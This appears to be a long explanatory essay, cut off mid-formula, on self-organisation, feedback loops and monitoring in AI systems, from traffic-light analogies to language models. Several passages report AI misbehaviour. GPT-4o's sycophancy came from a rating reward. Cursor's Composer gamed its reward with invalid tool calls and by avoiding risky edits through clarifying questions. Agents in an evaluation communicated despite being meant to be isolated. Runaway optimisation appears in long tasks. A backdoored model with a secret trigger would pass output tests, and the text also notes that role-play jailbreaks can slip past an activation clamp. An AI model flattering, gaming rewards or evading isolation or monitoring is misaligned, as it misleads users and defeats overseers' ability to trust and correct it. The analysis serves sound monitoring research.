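Entropy describes how ordered a system is at one moment. Tomforde, Kantert and Sick look at messages to detect a change of structure while it happens. They assume that components must communicate to form or dissolve a connection, so a reorganisation should alter the pattern of communication. An observer can then measure this change without knowing what the messages mean or how any component makes its decisions.

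One example is the green wave. Each traffic-light controller identifies its busiest approach and sends a partnership request to the controller upstream on that road. If that controller declines, it tries the one on the next busiest road. The partners then pass their preferred cycle times down the line, adopt the longest, and agree on when each light turns green. Once the wave is running, they exchange little more than regular "hello" messages. Around midday, when the main flow of commuters reverses, the controllers negotiate again and the pattern of messages changes.

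The measure compares the distribution of messages in an earlier time window, p, with the current one, q. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, over both directions. For a list of separate contacts, this comes to:

D = ½ Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>) · ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose a controller sends half its messages to its northern neighbour and half to its southern one, and in the next window sends 90 per cent north and 10 per cent south. Then D = ½ × (−0.4 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.1)), or about 0.44. If the split stayed the same in both windows, D would be 0.

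D becomes infinite in the most interesting case, when two components communicate for the first time, because the earlier share is then 0. Tomforde and colleagues note that the divergence has no upper limit and would prefer a measure between 0 and 1. One candidate is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each window with the average of the two. It stays finite for new contacts, and with base-2 logarithms it never exceeds 1.

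The observer also has to choose the windows. Comparing each window with the previous one can miss a slow change, while comparing every window with a fixed one from the start makes slow changes easier to find but oscillations harder. The windows need to be long enough to give reliable shares and short enough that little changes within them. Tomforde and colleagues suggest a few cycles of the system's control loop as a starting length.

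Tomforde and colleagues leave out messages to and from central units, so a fully centralised system scores zero. The method requires that the observer can see every message, that nobody forges a sender, and that messages from users are recognisable. It also fails if all components regularly broadcast to all others to settle the structure, because the pattern then looks the same every time. They described how the measure should behave for traffic lights but left simulations to later work.

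A change in workload can also raise D. If a road closes and a controller reports more queues to the same partner, the distribution shifts even though the connections haven't changed. When D rises, someone therefore still has to check whether the structure changed.

### Hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the systems in and around AI models.

| Case | Changes its own structure in use | Works without outside or central control | Control mechanisms |
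|---|---|---|---|
| Network during gradient training | No | No | One for all the weights |
| Frozen network | No | Nothing controls its structure | None |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Doubtful | No | Routers, but without feedback |
| Serving software with one scheduler | Yes | No | One for all the machines |
| Neural cellular automaton | Depends on what counts as structure | Yes | One per cell |

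Training produces a good deal of order by turning random weights into a network that can translate or write programs. But one algorithm calculates the change to every weight from a single global loss, and developers run it before deployment. Because the weights are parameters, even a model that kept learning in service would be adapting rather than self-organising, in Tomforde and colleagues' terms.

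The features that form inside the network are a better candidate for emergence, since no programmer specified them. Yet De Wolf and Holvoet expect emergent order to weaken gradually under damage, because no single part is responsible for it. The Llama model that could no longer write meaningful text after losing one weight doesn't fit this well. (Researchers also call an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small ones lack it. That is a comparison between separate models and involves no interaction over time.)

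In a frozen transformer, the attention layers recalculate for each input how strongly one token draws on another. All the possible connections exist beforehand, and the network applies the same formula to them whether its answers are good or bad. If this counted as a change of connections, and so as self-organisation, any program with an if-statement would also qualify, and the term would no longer exclude anything.

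### Routing among experts

A mixture-of-experts model makes this question harder. In many of its layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward network. A small trained router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, each of these layers has 256 experts that the router chooses from, eight for each token, plus one expert that processes every token (DeepSeek-AI, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*).

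The model chooses different components for each token as it runs. However, the router's weights are fixed, and it doesn't measure whether its choices turn out well, or repair or revise the structure it selects from. If the machine holding expert 17 crashed, the router would give that expert the same scores as before.

Routing also shows that the entropy measure can be misleading, because it assigns no emergence to the even spread of tokens that developers want. If tokens are spread evenly over 256 experts, the entropy is log₂ 256 = 8 bits and emergence is 0. If the router sent every token to the same eight experts, entropy would drop to 3 bits and emergence would rise to 5. Engineers call this routing collapse and try to prevent it, because the other 248 experts would go unused. To keep the load even during training, DeepSeek slightly lowers an expert's selection score when the expert is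 overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

Nobody prescribes which expert handles which tokens. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts in their model that specialised by subject and found no obvious ones. Texts on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The router did respond to form, and often sent, for instance, the indentation in program code to the same expert. This division of labour arose in training and stays fixed in use.

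The software that serves the model can reorganise itself, however. DeepSeek's software records how busy each expert is in live use, places extra copies of the busiest ones on other processors, and revises this arrangement periodically, for example every ten minutes. It changes which components exist and where the tokens go, so it meets Tomforde and colleagues' definition. A scheduler that moves work away from failed machines also meets it. Mühl and colleagues would reject a single scheduler for the whole service (k = 1) because it is a central point of failure. They would accept the artificial hormone system, in which each processor selects its own tasks. The order is not emergent in a strong sense in either case, because an engineer specified what counts as a good allocation.

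### Pictures that regrow

Neural cellular automata are trained by gradient descent, like language models, but run without central control. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, a grid of cells that together form a small picture, such as a lizard. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other twelve have no assigned meaning.

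To update, a cell combines its own numbers with those of its eight neighbours, passes them through a small network with about 8,000 weights, and adds the result to its own numbers. All the cells use the same weights. Only about half the cells, chosen at random, update at each step, so they need no common clock.

To train the network, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from a single living cell, ran the rule for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with the target picture, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. The cells learned to grow the picture, but in many automata it decayed or spread across the grid when the researchers ran the rule for longer. The researchers then also used pictures from earlier training runs as starting points, so that the rule had to preserve a finished picture as well as grow one, and this made the pictures stable.

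Next they damaged finished pictures by removing one half or cutting a square out of the middle. The lizard regrew to a fair extent, although its training had included no damage, but other pictures did worse. Finally, they erased random circles from some of the starting pictures during training, and the resulting automata were much better at regrowing what was missing.

This experiment can meet all four conditions for a check. The quantity is the difference from the target picture, the disturbance is a cut of known size, and the tester can fix a threshold beforehand. Stopping the updates is enough for the comparison run, because the hole then stays. A second comparison, with an automaton trained without damage, shows how much of the ability to repair damage developers have to train in.

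The repair also lasts, unlike a language model's response to ablation. Once the tail has regrown, the automaton is back in its earlier state and can regrow the tail if it is lost again. But the damage affects only the numbers stored in the cells. Each surviving cell still has the complete rule, just as each processor in Brinkschulte's vehicle had the complete artificial DNA. A fault in the shared weights would affect every cell, and no cell could correct it.

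The developers prescribed the cells' rule less than the final shape. They chose the lizard, and the training compared every result with it, but they didn't specify how a cell at the edge of a wound should behave. No cell holds a picture of the whole animal. The structure of links between neighbouring cells never changes, so a strict reader of Tomforde and colleagues would call the regrowth adaptation. De Wolf and Holvoet would call it self-organisation because they accept a spatial pattern as structure.

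Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, replaced the small network with logic gates, which training selects and connects. One of their automata learned to produce a checkerboard. The pattern still formed around a block of cells that the researchers had permanently switched off, and when they switched off a block temporarily, the pattern later filled it in again. A rule made of gates is also easier to inspect than one made of 8,000 weights.

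These systems draw small pictures, and it would be a mistake to expect a chatbot to behave the same way. Like them, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, but it passes through its layers once for each new token, and nobody has trained it to return to a particular finished state after damage.

### Groups of agents

Self-organisation is easiest to measure in groups of language-model agents that work on a task together and exchange messages. The operator's software delivers the messages, so it can record the sender, recipient, time and length of each, which is almost all the data that Tomforde and colleagues' method requires.

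Suppose six agents are writing a program, and halfway through, the developer removes the one that runs the tests. The developer measures the share of features that work at the end, and might count the work as recovered if it reaches nine tenths of the share in an undisturbed run. The developer then repeats the disturbed run, but lets each agent write only to the partners it already had. If the contacts shift and the work recovers in the free group but not in the restricted one, the reorganisation probably caused the recovery. If both groups recover, the agents coped in some other way, perhaps by each testing its own code.

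The developer needs many runs, because agents choose their words partly at random and will contact different partners even when nothing is wrong. Several undisturbed runs of the same task show the normal range of D. Only a value well above that range suggests a response to the disturbance.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found order that arose without any change in who contacted whom. They repeatedly paired LLM agents at random and rewarded them if both picked the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a larger population, yet whole populations settled on a single name. With ten names on the list, the entropy of the agents' choices is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and falls to 0 when everyone agrees.

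Some populations favoured particular names even though the agents showed no such preference when tested individually. This fits De Wolf and Holvoet's requirement that the order be new compared with the parts. But the researchers chose the pairings throughout, so the network of contacts did not organise itself. An observer who calculated only D from the contacts would have found only chance variation.

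Agreement gets harder when agents can communicate only with fixed neighbours. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave groups of agents classic problems from distributed computing, such as choosing colours so that no two neighbours match, or electing exactly one leader. Some of the best models of 2025 did well in small networks, but results got worse as the networks grew, up to a maximum of 100 agents. A group that elects a leader creates a central controller for itself, so it may start out strongly self-organised in Schmeck's sense and become weakly self-organised.

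Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked agents to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target and told them only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl then tested whether the agents' past choices predicted the group's behaviour better together than separately.

Without further instructions, the groups showed such joint patterns over time, but little alignment between the agents. Giving each agent a persona led to stable differences between them. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement one another. A message log from this game would be empty, so the divergence measure would miss the coordination. The experiment also shows that the line between data and instructions is blurred, because the prompt told the agents to consider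 each other but didn't tell any of them which number to choose.

Developers don't always want agents to coordinate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Even one confirmed contact shows that isolation has failed, but a log can reliably detect contact only if it covers every route the agents could use.

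Whether coordination between agents helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several arrangements of agent groups. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a group with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On web navigation, a decentralised group did about 9 per cent better than a single agent, while a centralised group did almost no better. On tasks that require a long sequence of dependent steps, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

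More freedom to organise doesn't steadily improve cooperation either. An abstract in ARCS's programme describes MARLCoop, a simulation in which agents with different sensors and computing power must trade data and services to finish tasks on time. The agents use reinforcement learning and are not language models. Cooperation was strong in groups designed to be highly cooperative and in groups whose members learned all their behaviour, but mixtures of the two sometimes coordinated worse than either.

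## Regulatory feedback: keeping a quantity within bounds

A system can reorganise itself thoroughly without changing its waiting times or error rates. Keeping a quantity at a useful level requires regulatory feedback, which means measuring it, comparing the reading with a desired value or range, and acting to reduce the difference. Richter uses this term for the observer/controller as a whole. A correction that is too strong or too late can make things worse by pushing the quantity past its target.

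### The parts of a loop

An electronic shower mixer set to 38 degrees has all the parts of a feedback loop:

- a sensor, here a thermometer in the water;
- a desired range, say 37 to 39 degrees;
- an action, which is turning the valve;
- a strength k, the share of the measured error that one correction removes;
- a delay, the time before a change in the water shows up in the reading.

Let e<sub>t</sub> be the error at step t, in degrees above 38. If the thermometer sits right at the valve, each step removes k times the current error:

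e<sub>t+1</sub> = e<sub>t</sub> − k · e<sub>t</sub> = (1 − k) · e<sub>t</sub>

The error shrinks towards zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0 and 2. The temperature approaches the target gradually when k is between 0 and 1, and overshoots by less each time when k is between 1 and 2.

Now move the thermometer to the far end of the hose, so that every reading is one step old:

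e<sub>t+1</sub> = e<sub>t</sub> − k · e<sub>t−1</sub>

This lowers the limit for k from 2 to 1. To see why, look for errors that change by the same factor z at every step. They have to satisfy z² − z + k = 0, and the two solutions of this equation multiply to k. If k is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, which means that the error swings back and forth and its swings change by a factor of √k per step. They shrink only if k is below 1. (If k is between 0 and ¼, the error dies out without swinging.)

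With k = 1.2, the position of the thermometer decides everything. Say the boiler suddenly delivers hotter water, and the shower is 10 degrees too hot:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, fresh reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, reading one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

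A real valve would soon reach its end stops, and the water would alternate between scalding and freezing.

The mixer can fix this by making weaker corrections, since k = 0.5 works in either position, or by waiting after each correction until the reading reflects it. With a pause of one step, any k up to 2 works again, though corrections come half as often. This is why an organic controller waits for a time Δt before it evaluates its last action.

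Engineers call a sudden, lasting change like the hotter boiler a step disturbance. A tester can use one to measure a loop without opening the device, and only has to cause the disturbance and measure the quantity that the loop regulates. In the bottom row of the table, the error stays the same for one step and then falls by 12, so the delay is one step and the strength is 12/10 = 1.2.

### Traffic lights that regulate themselves

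Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, argues that traffic lights should work out their timing while they run, and applies the observer/controller design to do it. One example is an arterial road in Karlsruhe, where traffic dropped sharply during Germany's World Cup match against England on the afternoon of Sunday 27 June 2010. No ordinary Sunday timetable for the lights would have allowed for that drop.

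The sensors are induction loops in the road, which count cars. The goal is to keep the average waiting time low, weighted by the number of cars in each stream:

t<sub>D</sub> = Σ M<sub>i</sub> · t<sub>i</sub> / Σ M<sub>i</sub>

where M<sub>i</sub> is the flow of cars in stream i and t<sub>i</sub> their average wait. The loops can't measure waiting directly. For lights with fixed timing plans, a standard formula estimates it from the flows and the green times, so part of this "sensor" is a model that can be wrong.

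The controller acts by switching to a new timing plan, within limits set by a traffic engineer, such as a minimum green time. It chooses among known plans in real time. If a traffic pattern is unfamiliar, it uses the plan for the most similar known pattern until its second level finds a better one in simulation.

Prothmann also had to choose how many cycles of the lights to average over when estimating the flow, and chose ten. Averaging over only two picks up changes sooner but exaggerates chance variation. If 20 cars arrive per cycle on average, independently of one another, the typical chance error is about 16 per cent over two cycles and 7 per cent over ten. But with 90-second cycles, a ten-cycle average takes 15 minutes to reflect a sudden change fully. Every loop with a noisy sensor faces this trade-off, because averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the response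 to real changes.

Kantert and colleagues tested the system by blocking a road in a simulated network with 27 sets of traffic lights. The blockage began after 25 minutes, lasted 40 minutes and affected both directions. They compared three kinds of control, averaged over five runs each, against a target flow of 7,000 vehicles an hour:

| Control | Vehicles an hour | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 5,250 | 1,750 |
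| Adaptive lights | 5,534 | 1,466 |
| Adaptive lights and rerouting | 6,312 | 688 |

Adaptive lights alone recovered 16 per cent of the shortfall, and adding rerouting raised this to 61 per cent. Longer green phases elsewhere help traffic that can still move, but not drivers heading towards the closed road. Rerouting addresses the cause of the loss by sending those drivers another way. The blocked road carried no traffic under any of the three control setups.

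The absolute figures are less certain than the ranking. Kantert and colleagues state that eight vehicles an hour travel from each of 28 places to each of the others. That makes 8 × 28 × 27 = 6,048 vehicles an hour, less than both the target and the flow they report with rerouting.

Rerouting can also overcorrect. Sommer, in *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, warns that if most drivers follow the recommended detour, they may cause a new jam there. The loop's strength depends partly on the share of drivers who follow the signs, which the road authority doesn't control. A sign that works well when one driver in eight obeys it might make traffic swing between two routes when everyone does.

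### When adapting is the fault

In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt*, Tomforde and Goller (2020) argue that a system can adapt too much. They observe that most designs adapt whenever they detect a change, regardless of how often they have already done so. Each adaptation can set off more in neighbouring systems, and people stop accepting a system whose behaviour keeps changing. Tomforde and Goller want to establish how much adaptation to expect in each situation rather than set a fixed maximum, because a road closure justifies far more adjustments than a quiet morning.

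*On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour in continuously changing environments* (Goller and Tomforde, 2021) raises the concern that every component may have a perfectly good reason for each change while the system as a whole oscillates. In the shower equation, two controllers that each correct the same error with a strength of 0.7, using readings one step old, are both stable alone. Together they have a strength of 1.4, and the error grows. The software around an AI model can have the same problem. If an agent framework, a client library and a gateway each try a failing request three times, one request can become 27 when the server is already struggling.

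To detect such trouble, Goller and Tomforde compare the distribution of each component's recent settings with its distribution in an earlier window. A component counts as unstable if the two differ by more than a threshold, and unusual fluctuations in the number of unstable components indicate a problem. The method can miss steady oscillation. If a setting swings back and forth by the same amount and each window covers whole swings, both windows contain the same values and the component counts as stable.

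A desired range also helps prevent needless adaptation. A mixer that acts only when the water is colder than 37 or hotter than 39 degrees ignores small fluctuations but tolerates a small error.

### Training is a loop that ends

Gradient descent is also a feedback loop. It measures an error, the loss, and changes the weights to reduce it. The earlier example was a network with a single weight, w, that had to turn an input of 3 into an output of 9. The right weight is 3, and the slope of the loss is 18 · (w − 3). Each training step therefore corrects the weight by 18η times its distance from 3, where η is the step size. This is the shower equation with k = 18η. With η = 0.01, k is 0.18 and the weight moves slowly towards 3. With η = 0.12, k is 2.16 and the weight jumps from 2 to 4.16 and then to 1.65, landing further from 3 each time.

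Deployment normally cuts this feedback loop because the model's weights stay fixed, whatever errors it makes. If users start asking about a new tax law, the model's error on those questions can rise for months. Skilful training reduces the initial error, but the error can still grow unless something compares the model's answers with correct ones and corrects the model.

The statement that a model "learned from feedback" describes how developers made it and is not evidence that anything regulates it now. Anyone who claims that a model is regulated has to name a sensor that works during use and an action that depends on its readings. Some deployed models have such feedback loops around them, and the loops differ greatly in speed.

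### A floor under an activation

The fastest feedback loop acts on every token. Chat models usually answer as a helpful assistant but can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's normal answers to get a direction v in the activations, the Assistant Axis. The product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far a set of activations h points in that direction, and so how much the model is acting as its usual self.

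Their intervention, activation capping, puts a floor τ under this measurement:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the measurement is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the measurement is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the measurement up to 5.

Lu and colleagues got useful effects only when they applied the rule to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with the floor at about the average value for the model's normal answers. This floor must also alter some ordinary answers, so it matters how much ability the model loses.

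Lu and colleagues measured harm with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests, covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and some settings raised them slightly. But the researchers chose the best settings by their results on these same tests, which tends to make results look better than they are. Without capping, 65 to 89 per cent of such prompts succeeded, depending on the model, so a cut of nearly 60 per cent still leaves roughly 26 to 36 per cent succeeding.

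Whether a clamp counts as feedback depends on which quantity we consider. It clearly counts for the activation, because it has a sensor, a desired range and an action. Below the floor, its strength is 1 and it acts on a current reading, so one correction removes the whole error.

The case is much weaker for harmful behaviour. The clamp can prevent some harmful answers, but its rule does not measure whether an answer does harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many roles, the correlation between position on the axis in one turn and harmful answers in the next was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. If an attacker found a way to get harmful answers while the measurement stayed above τ, the clamp would do nothing.

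A measurement can also return to normal without being regulated. In one conversation without capping, Qwen gave advice on insider trading while playing an information broker. After several ordinary how-to questions, the measurement rose back to its usual range, and the model refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position. The simplest reading is that the position follows the input, so the model recovered because the disturbance had stopped.

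The effect of capping is harder to judge in longer conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a simulated user in distress became increasingly isolated. Without capping, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, while with capping it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. But they used the same user messages both times, so the test left out the feedback loop between user and model, in which a real person might have reacted to the capped replies, for better or worse.

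Anyone with enough computing power can run the whole step test on a model with downloadable weights. The tester holds a normal conversation, introduces a role at turn five and keeps it in force, then records the measurement and the rate of harmful answers with and without the clamp. On a hosted service, a tester can still introduce the role and count harmful answers, but only the operator can read the activations, report how often the floor took effect, or switch it off. Lu and colleagues list use in real products as an open problem. They did not test reasoning models or any of the most capable models of the time.

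### Retraining on what users do

A much slower loop runs through the developer, which collects signals from users, trains the model on them and releases new weights. Users then respond to the updated model, producing new signals. The loop regulates whatever the signals measure, which may not be what users need.

The best-documented failure is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate more agreeable answers higher, so this reward can favour agreeableness. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

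The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on a similar sensor, and repeated readings from a biased sensor can't reveal its bias. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

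Staff made the correction. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the team was sure something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. The service was adaptable in Schmeck's terms, because people had to restore it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Flattery may please users today and disappoint them in a month, so long-term satisfaction should be a better sensor, but it is also a slower one. If satisfaction takes a month to show and the company updates the model every week, four updates go out before the first one's effect is visible. By the shower equation, the company would then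 need to make smaller changes or wait longer between them.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has instead shortened the delay. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

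The speed also keeps the training data current, since nearly all of it comes from the version that the company is about to change. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions would raise the risk of overshooting, or pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. They report modest gains for Composer 1.5 in a comparison between groups of users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

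Composer also learned two ways to game the signal. One was to make an invalid tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty because Cursor originally discarded any example with such a call. If success scores 1 point and failure scores −1, a valid attempt at a task the model solves 30 per cent of the time averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, while a discarded attempt scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

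Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. Cursor noticed the problem because it also tracked how often the model edited code, and saw that rate falling steeply. Cursor then changed the reward.

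Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less convincing where users enjoy the fault, as they did with GPT-4o. A second measurement helped at Cursor, the editing rate, which did not simply repeat the reward. OpenAI's expert testers provided a second measurement of a kind, but the company overruled them.

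RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of such a loop for code completion. The editor reports a success if the user accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab within ten seconds, and a failure otherwise. This signal is fast but crude, because it records a failure when a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a suggestion before accepting it, and a success when a programmer quickly accepts code with a bug.

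A single outsider can't apply a proper step disturbance to these loops, because one person's ratings have little effect among millions, and organising thousands of people to give false ratings would be an attack on the service. But an outsider can send the same 200 requests every few hours and record, say, how often the model edits code and how often it asks a question instead. A sudden jump suggests a new version, and a slow trend over many versions suggests that something is pushing the model in one direction. The operator can learn much more by reversing a known share of the ratings in a test copy, measuring how far the next version moves, and comparing it with a copy whose weights stay frozen. Only the operator knows how the signals are converted into rewards, which is where the fault was in both of Composer's tricks.

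### Agents told to hold a number steady

A language model can also be the controller. An agent that manages a budget, a stockroom or a greenhouse repeatedly reads a number, compares it with its instructions and chooses an action. Many such tasks require homeostasis, or keeping a quantity near a target when too much is as bad as too little. If the target is 100, the penalty might be (x − 100)², which is the same for 130 as for 70. An agent that pushes x as high as it can will do very badly.

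Discussions of AI safety have long centred on agents that maximise one quantity without limit. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) tests whether this worry applies to language models, which may seem safer because they predict text and have no built-in quantity to maximise. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) puts models into simple environments that run for many steps. In some, the model has to keep one quantity at its target, and in others several at once. In further environments, the model has to balance objectives that have no upper limit.

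The models sometimes began pushing a single quantity up without limit, even though the task was to balance several quantities or stay near a target. This began at different points in a run, but the models usually behaved in similar ways afterwards. This fault differs from the swings of a badly tuned mixer, which always turns the valve in the right direction for the reading it has. A runaway agent keeps adding when the reading is already too high, so its actions no longer respond correctly to the error.

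Because the failures start late, a short test can miss them. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through a 20-step test, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps. The experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may fail less often or later.

This is the easiest loop around an AI model for an outsider to check, because the tester supplies the sensor, the target and the environment. Suppose an agent has to keep 100 units in a stockroom that loses 10 units at every step, and the tester removes another 30 at step 50. A well-behaved agent orders 40 units once and then goes back to ordering 10. Its correction has a strength of 1, because it ordered 30 extra units for a shortfall of 30. If the agent keeps ordering 40, the stock rises to 130 and then 160, and the loop has broken.

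This setup also allows the comparison run that is hard to arrange inside a network. The tester repeats the trial but shows the agent a stock of 100 at every step, whatever the real figure is. An agent that regulates by its readings should leave the stock at 70. If the stock recovers anyway, the agent was not responding to the reading, and its success in the normal run is not evidence of feedback. In a further run, the tester could show the agent only the latest reading, without its earlier actions. If the runaway behaviour disappears, the likely cause is the growing record of past actions in the prompt.

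Adding a delivery delay of one step makes the task harder. An agent that orders 10 units plus the whole visible shortfall will order 40, still find only 70 units in stock at the next step, and order 40 again, which pushes the stock up to 130. It then orders nothing until the surplus is gone, reacts too late again, and the stock keeps swinging between 90 and 110. An agent that takes account of goods already on the way avoids this, and the tester can tell from the order log which kind of agent it is. If the model runs on a hosted service, the tester should also repeat the first run at the end, because the operator may have changed the model or its standing instructions during the tests. Only the operator can rule out such a change.

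## Observation: what can be seen of a deployed model's state

Every feedback loop depends on its sensor, which in an organic system is the observer. A faulty sensor caused both GPT-4o's flattery and Composer's tricks. Richter and colleagues designed the observer/controller for systems whose overall behaviour is sometimes completely unexpected, yet the observer reads only variables that its designers chose, such as queue length or packet loss. The designers chose these because they knew how they affect performance, but nobody chose a language model's activations on that basis.

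### Observability

In control theory, the state of a system is a set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and records its outputs for long enough can work out its state.

The state of a car driving at a constant speed consists of its position x and its speed v, and each second x increases by v. If a sensor reports the position as 100 metres and a second later as 120, the speed must be 20 metres per second, so one sensor reveals both numbers. A sensor that reports only the speed gives 20 wherever the car is, so the position is unobservable however many readings the sensor takes.

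A linear system with n state variables, x<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax<sub>t</sub>, and outputs y<sub>t</sub> = Cx<sub>t</sub> is observable if and only if the rows of C, CA, …, CA<sup>n−1</sup> together have rank n, which means that n of them are linearly independent. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2, while the speed sensor gives (0, 1) twice, which has rank 1.

The operator of a language model can record its internal values as it runs. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each of which updates a running total of 8,192 numbers. Recording only the total after each layer gives 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 values per token. With the weights, the text so far and the random draws, the operator can also reproduce the next token. In control theory terms, the network's state is fully observable.

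But the operator wants to know things like whether the answer will be right or whether the user is being deceived. The 655,360 values have no assigned meanings, and no known formula derives this information from them. Often the only reliable way to find out what a model will do is to run it and judge the result.

An outsider can see only a model's outputs, and models with different weights can give identical outputs. The difference is harmless if an engineer has just reordered the hidden units, but dangerous if someone has trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, because every test without the phrase gives the same result as a clean model. As with the speed sensor, repeating such tests doesn't help.

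### Drift in the inputs

The easiest thing to monitor is what users send. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of drift, where x is an input and y the right answer:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) doesn't. More people ask about tax, and the right answers stay the same.
- In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) doesn't. A spam filter receives more spam, but the spam looks as it did before.
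- In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. Parliament passes a new tax law, and the same question now has a different answer.

To detect covariate shift, an operator can sort requests by subject and compare the shares in two periods, using the same divergence D as for messages between agents. If tax questions rise from 5 to 15 per cent of all requests, D is about 0.06. If the law changes but people ask the same questions, D is 0, even though many answers are now wrong. D also rises when users turn to a subject the model handles well. Input drift is therefore a reason to doubt old test results, but it doesn't show that answers have got worse.

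Detecting concept drift requires correct answers, and Rauba and colleagues point out that these are often not available immediately. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan, and most questions to a chatbot never get a verified answer.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. Rauba and colleagues give an example in which a faulty sensor corrupts 80 per cent of the labels in one batch of data, and a system that retrains on that batch does worse than one that does nothing. They want the monitoring system to assign probabilities to possible causes, such as 95 per cent for bad data, 3 per cent for concept drift and 2 per cent for overfitting. They measure the certainty of this diagnosis by its entropy, which here is about a third of a bit out of a possible 1.6. Low entropy means only that most of the probability is on one cause. In their implementation a language model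 makes the diagnosis, and it can favour the wrong cause.

### Repeated test questions

A fixed set of questions with known answers measures quality directly, but it takes a surprisingly large set to notice a small decline. Suppose accuracy falls from p₁ = 0.95 to p₂ = 0.93. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, a tester needs

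n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

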